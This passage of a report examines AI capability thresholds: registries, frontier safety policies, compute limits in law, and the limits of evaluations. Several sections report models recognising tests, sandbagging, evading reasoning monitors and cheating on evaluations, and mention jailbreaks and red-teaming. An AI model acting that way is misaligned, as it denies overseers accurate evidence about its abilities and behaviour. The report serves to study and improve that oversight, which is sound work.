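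A well-staffed system can realistically process a filing in two months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). China's list had 190 entries in August 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It then gained about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. These figures show that a state can process many filings, but they don't measure how thoroughly it tests each model.

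They don't show the size of the queue either, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing. The rest were not necessarily all waiting, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

Wilson proposes matching the review to the risk, with a faster route for minor updates to approved platforms and a full review for tools that handle sensitive data. China's lighter registration procedure also saves work, since an application that uses a filed model does not need another review of that model's training. Both depend on someone correctly judging that a change is minor or that the model is the one already filed. The Senate approves the whole product, which avoids the delay but lets new models reach staff without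 any review. A capability threshold would not remove the delay, since each new model would still need testing.

A list that is updated slowly can also keep people on an old model after a safer one has come out. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens in Congress, because neither chamber publishes model versions or approval dates. Newer models are not always safer, and one that refuses more harmful requests may also be better at hacking, so automatically approving the latest version would be a poor solution. An operator can give each approval an expiry date and start reviewing the replacement before then. Suppliers may also withdraw old models. An organisation that had approved only the three GLM-5 models on CloudBase would have had no approved model to use there on 9 October, unless it had already reviewed GLM-5.3.

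Finally, a list may favour established suppliers, which can afford lawyers, test accounts and months without sales. The Senate's three approved products all come from very large companies, although that could equally reflect what staff wanted or which companies offered suitable security. The 510(k) route favours devices that resemble something already on sale. In China, developers can use the quicker procedure only if they build on a model that has already completed filing, which brings business to the companies that filed early.

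China's list is nevertheless not limited to a few technology companies. The registered applications that Sabio describes include products from hospitals, an appliance maker and a city's telephone helpline. Publishing the requirements and the submission process, as Wilson recommends for the House, would help smaller suppliers decide whether applying is worth the cost. Replacing the list with a threshold might not help them much, because safety tests also cost money and a small developer has fewer sales to cover the expense.

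## Capability thresholds in the safety policies of AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use thresholds to decide what to release. They set these out in frontier safety policies, which are published rules for testing a company's most capable models and handling the risks found. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Under these policies, the company that built the model usually also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to release it.

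### From a threat to a decision

To set a capability threshold, a company first identifies a threat and then defines the capability that would make it possible. One threat in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is that someone with an undergraduate science degree builds a biological weapon with a model's help. The corresponding threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

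Next, testers check whether the model has that capability. Anthropic's testers had to use versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around the safeguards. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as fine-tuning or better software around the model, and forecast whether the results would improve before the next full round of tests.

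If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic expected that it might apply stronger safeguards for long periods to models that nobody had shown to be close to the threshold.

A model that crossed the biological threshold needed protection against both misuse and theft. For misuse, Anthropic had to arrange red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help from it consistently. Anthropic set no pass mark like the 95 out of 100 in the invented agency's rule, because a sensible figure would depend on how quickly the company could detect and fix jailbreaks. For theft, it had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, among others. It excluded state hackers who specifically targeted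 Anthropic, reasoning that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those weren't enough, it had to replace the model with a less capable one. If it could not protect the model's weights, it had to delete them. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

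The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. Before deployment, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but they didn't need approval from either.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, keeping capability thresholds but changing what happens when a model crosses one. Version 3.4 (2026) pairs each threshold with measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

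The difference between Anthropic's plans for its own models and its recommendations for the industry depends on the capability threshold. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends security that would probably have to withstand attempts by states to steal the model weights. Its own plan for these models is to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Anthropic could therefore deploy such a model with weaker safeguards than it thinks the industry needs.

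The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, and systems that could automate research. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation. Williams and Freund note that version 3 dropped it without explanation.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Because crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to pause or pay for expensive safeguards, the company had an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed it. Any threshold with expensive consequences creates the same incentive.

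Anthropic keeps some of the stronger commitments, but only under certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall protection. Neither condition holds if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation the company is most worried about.

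The earlier commitment to pause was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that, from its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. They still consider dropping the commitment a real loss, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending deployment would attract as much. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

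Their overall view of the new version became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued two new publications, the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and they cover some models that only its employees use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking the policy.

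One of these goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, which illustrates Williams and Freund's complaint that the company assesses its own work.

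The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. But the case for going ahead may depend heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, which is the argument most likely to be used to excuse weak safeguards. When it does, Version 3 now also requires the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report.

### The numerical test for automated AI research

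Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to automate all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the lower threshold and kept a form of the higher one. For models that reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had committed to making a full case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. Version 3 dropped that commitment too, though Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

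Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the remaining threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Since progress compounds, this squares the yearly growth. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of the algorithms, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year and not 18-fold. With *b* for the yearly growth factor at the baseline and *g* for the factor that Anthropic observes or expects, the condition is:

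> The rate of progress has doubled if and only if *g* ≥ *b*².

Anthropic must compare *g* with two baselines, and *g* must pass both. One is the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models.

Hiring more researchers or buying more chips could also double the rate of progress, so automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration. Anthropic added in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without it. This was the second revision of the definition in less than five months, and the company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize."

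Within weeks, a real case came close to the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. That difference is probably much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring AI progress.

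METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026) disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the assessment's public findings that the threshold had been passed by early November. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

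Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if acceleration is the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company and one evaluator.

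On 9 November Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day it stated in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

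This makes the test awkward as a deployment gate. In the threshold rule from the first section, *s*(*x*) is the score of the system *x* that somebody wants to deploy, but this test measures a company's rate of progress, so crossing the threshold does not identify which model to hold back. The test does let Anthropic act before the dangerous model exists. Benchmark results come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof might respond too late.

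Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for security threats, testing its models' alignment systematically and starting ambitious security projects. The plan doesn't include a pause, but on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay to training.

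Version 3.4 was still the latest when Cotra wrote in November. It lets Anthropic pause whenever the company thinks it should, but requires a delay only under the conditions about competitors. The November pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop once it had dropped the commitment. But if the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also end it without showing that it has met any particular standard.

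### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of risk. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the "Critical" level could open new ones. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, since a model can be stolen or cause harm inside the company before then.

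This higher level may already have had practical consequences. OpenAI paused work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each level so that staff can prepare a response before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. For some thresholds for AI research capabilities, it extends this review to large-scale use by its own staff.

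| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, with early work on misalignment |
| Top threshold for AI research | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled rate of progress | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |
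| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Stronger measures are recommendations for the industry | OpenAI may lower its requirements and must say so publicly | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

OpenAI's factor of five and Anthropic's factor of two measure different things, so the higher factor isn't necessarily more permissive. OpenAI compares the time between generations of models and requires the faster pace to last for several months, while Anthropic compares growth in overall capabilities and can act on a forecast. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI research, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Anthropic removed its own lower threshold in version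 3.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do before Anthropic published version 3 of its policy. Anthropic's change was more prominent because it had described its policy as a public commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The three companies' policies differ less in practice than their wording suggests.

### How the policies score

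The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

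The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the improvement would therefore require no new ideas, but even this combined framework would fall well short of the standard the researchers took from other industries.

Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. A company that has not decided what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable has no clear basis for choosing one capability threshold over another. The companies also generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

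The study graded what companies wrote, so a company could score badly despite good practices if its document was vague, or score well with a detailed document that it ignored. The scores also depend on the standard used. Engineers in older industries can often estimate failure rates from long experience, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a numerical risk tolerance is harder to apply to AI. A company could still publish one and explain its estimates.

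### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a proxy for capability rather than writing capability thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

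A developer can estimate compute before training starts, without any agreement on what counts as dangerous help with a weapon. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European limit.

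Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. A fixed compute limit would then miss models as capable as those it once covered. The EU partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below its limit as posing systemic risk. A provider can also argue that a model above the limit does not pose such a risk.

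Crossing either compute threshold imposes duties but does not by itself block deployment. In the EU, providers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In California, a developer above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework.

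These state laws therefore use compute to decide who must have a policy and let each company choose the capability thresholds in it. This avoids writing into law a technical test that might soon be out of date. It also means a company with a weak policy can comply with the law, as long as it describes the policy honestly and follows it. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so a state cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

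Williams and Freund argued that if competition prevents companies from pausing, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since done so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside companies. The legislation would also limit the speed of AI progress to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Such a law could apply a threshold to every domestic competitor at once. However, a speed limit would need a measure of progress that regulators could check, and Anthropic has found such a measure hard to define even for its own use.

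The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the listed "precursor" traits. The case for including precursors resembles Anthropic's case for acting on forecasts, since a ban that applied only after someone had built a superintelligence could come too late. In November the magazine Reason criticized the bill in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Any list of traits risks this, because current models already have many abilities that a superintelligence would need, such as writing software and planning long tasks. A legal test therefore has to state how much of an ability is too much and how a court would measure it.

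## How well tests can place a model above or below a threshold

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because it could not tell from its tests which side of a threshold a model was on. Its announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in which some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company had substantial doubts about whether they had crossed it.

Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer make a strong case that a given model's risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, since a model may answer hard biology questions and still be little help to an untrained person in a laboratory. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, especially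 because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is generally harder than showing that it has one. A model that completes a task once can do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. Under the threshold rule, a model below the limit needs no special safeguards, so the most dangerous errors are those that make a capable model look weak.

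### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can become useless for a threshold well before any model gets full marks. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test can still rank models, because they get many of the questions wrong. But that score can't support the claim that the model knows less than an expert, which is the kind of claim an evaluator would need to argue that the model is low-risk.

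METR's tests of software skills also had too few tasks that were hard for the latest models. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Most tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes an expanded set of tasks, already acknowledged that relatively few of them were too hard for the latest models.

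With few hard tasks left, the estimates became very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had set its limit at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model was above or below it. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

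METR then built harder tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially on these tests. On METR's original tests, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year. If biological ability grew at a similar rate, a year-long laboratory study would describe a model far behind the newest one by the time the study ended.

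Harder tests also cost more, because people have to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the rate of growth METR estimates, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed four months later by one with a 32-hour horizon.

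METR's November report also covered work that cannot be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

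These results matter for thresholds on automated AI research because a company that replaced its research staff with AI would need it to choose research directions as well as write code. Tests with checkable answers are the easiest to run, but they stop being useful soonest as models improve. Tests of judgement are closer to what the threshold describes, but people have to mark them, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

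### Where to set the limit on a scale

Suppose a company has a good test and wants to set its limit in hours. METR's calculation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. With *t* for that time, *h* for the model's time horizon and *β* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

> Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

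When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* reports METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos as 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80%. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.83, which gives the model a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task. A rule that permitted any model with a 50% time horizon below 40 hours would permit this one, but an attacker who could make three independent attempts at such a task would succeed about two times in three. Attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the real figure would probably be lower. Even so, a 50% success rate is more suitable for comparing models than for limiting what attackers can do.

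A tenfold increase in time horizon isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A company that extrapolated from early gains could misjudge how soon a model would reach the threshold.

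The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. An error that affects all models equally leaves the growth rate unchanged, so it matters less for forecasting, but it could lead an operator to place a model on the wrong side of a fixed limit.

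### Ability that a test does not draw out

Testers also have to limit how much time and computing power they give a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, caps the amount of text a model can process in some cyber tests and uses simple software to run it as an agent. In a passage that Flare quotes, AISI acknowledges that this "artificially lowers success rates" and understates what models could do with more resources. It uses the limits anyway because they keep time horizons measurable and let it compare models. When a test decides whether a model may be deployed, the same limits make it more likely that a model above the threshold will be wrongly cleared.

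AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and it did better with more computing power. No earlier model had completed the simulation, so the three successes showed a new ability. But ten attempts were too few to establish how reliably the model could complete the attack, because the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

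The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the simulated networks were small and weakly defended and nobody was trying to stop the intruder. The cap can make a result understate the model's ability, while the weak defences can make it overstate the model's success against a real company, and these errors don't cancel predictably.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability, so SecureBio left refused answers out of its scores and tested a version of the model without biological safeguards. OpenAI provided that version and suggested ways to get the best performance from it. Without such help, an outside tester would have found it harder to measure the model's full ability.

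Users may develop better tools and methods for working with a model after it has been tested. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models to look for flaws in its products. The rate fell after the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. A test before that work would have given a lower estimate of what the same model could do. Such improvements by users are one reason to test a model again even if its provider has changed nothing.

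### Benchmarks and real attacks

A test can also measure the wrong part of a threat. To break into a system, an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Anthropic had announced large gains in both for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit building, and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

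The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Published flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to secure software, but spending on the search had also surged, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase was due to a better model. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there are no good benchmarks for the ability that had worried people most, which was finding serious unknown flaws in important software.

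Individual users' reports do not settle whether a model is above or below a threshold. According to Axios, the lead developer of Curl, a widely used open-source program, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug and raised several false alarms. That could mean that the model is weak at finding flaws, or that Curl has few left to find.

A company with a threshold for building exploits could have acted on Epoch's findings, but the result would have been ambiguous for a company with a threshold for finding flaws. A single score for "cyber ability" would not have shown this difference.

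### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour rely on the model acting in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual, which would make a test of its tendencies misleading, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

When developers release a model, they now report signs that it recognized it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, although both it and GPT-6.2 Sol, the other new model, scored about the same as the predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

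Mowshowitz argues that equal scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often. That is possible, but the scores can't confirm it, since a model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. This is a problem for a deployment gate because a model that behaves well only during tests can get the same score as one that behaves equally well elsewhere.

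Testers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that it was unlikely to be doing this. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident still that the measured abilities were not misleading.

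That check may work less well on newer models. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now. A developer could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but only after some people are using the model.

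### What a clean result allows

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent harmful requests to a filter, and the filter stops them all. If *p* is the true chance that it misses a request, the chance of seeing no misses is:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For *p* = 1%, this comes to 4.9%, so a filter that misses one request in 100 would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no misses. At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a miss.

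The calculation depends on the trials being independent and similar to later use. Three hundred rewordings of one request count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, and once one finds a wording that works, others can copy it. Running more trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the testers never looked for, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had passed its tests.

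Some tests have far fewer than 300 items. One exploratory test for GPT-6.2 asks whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results from seven academics (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). If a model got 15 of the 21 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 48% to 89%, so guessing couldn't be ruled out. The academics had not shared the results publicly, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but unpublished results are hard to collect in large numbers.

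### Sorting 100 models

The harm from test errors depends on how many of the models are dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 are, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It catches 8 dangerous models, misses 2, and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones, so more than half of the 17 models it flags are safe.

Now keep the test the same and change the number of dangerous models:

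| Dangerous models in 100 | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held back | Share of passed models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 18% |

A pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as dangerous models become more common, even if the test's accuracy stays the same. An agency that found its test reliable with last year's models could be wrong to rely on it as much this year.

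A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If the agency held back any model that either test flagged, two such tests would miss only 4% of dangerous models, or 0.4 of the 10 on average, while holding back about 17 of the 90 safe ones. But if both tests miss a model for the same reason, such as weak tools or the model recognising that it is being tested, the second adds little.

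### Safety margins

The size of a safety margin should depend on how uncertain the measurement is, and it has to be very large when the test is nearly too easy for the models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate. A company that wanted similar confidence that a model was below a 24-hour threshold would have to hold back any model with an estimate above about 4.4 hours. If estimates double every four months, models would reach that lower limit about ten months before they reached 24 hours.

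The company would also need to allow for progress before the next test. In January 2026 Cotra, who follows these measurements for work, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leading model. Cotra concluded in March that the forecast had been much too conservative.

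A margin works best when the size of the error is known. A confidence interval describes random variation in the results, but it doesn't account for abilities the test missed because the model lacked better tools or deliberately underperformed. If the company doesn't know how large those effects are, it can't calculate a margin to cover them. A generous guess may be better than no margin, but it will block more models that are safe.

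### Safeguards when results are unclear

When test results were unclear, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as its policy then required. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse for the relevant models, including classifiers that screen requests and answers. It later judged that these had been feasible at a reasonable cost. For a company in that position, wrongly flagging a safe model leads to an unnecessary filter, which is a much smaller loss than not releasing the model.

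This makes the result of the capability test less important than the test of the safeguards. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the high-risk requests in one benchmark. Previous pre-release models had refused them all. The full product still blocked every request, but an attacker might get past the filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals matter as a second layer. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that benchmark.

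Precaution is harder at higher levels of risk. Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company unsure whether a model needed that level of protection could not add it as a precaution, and would have to hold the model back or accept the risk. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act. It could impose safeguards on its own models on suspicion alone, but its evidence was too weak to make a strong case that the whole industry should do the same.

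### Written safety arguments and outside review

When no single test is decisive, a developer can write out its whole safety case, which can combine test scores with evidence about safeguards, security and likely attackers, and ask outsiders to look for mistakes. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says METR reviewed a pilot report of this kind that autumn, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

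Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this review.

Reviewers can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but they often have to rely on the same uncertain measurements as the company. In its assessment of research at Anthropic in October 2026, METR saw extensive confidential evidence but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

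Reviewers also need time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That was enough time to find a missing safeguard and test the replacement, but a laboratory trial of the kind Anthropic supported would have taken far longer than the 22 days from first access to release.

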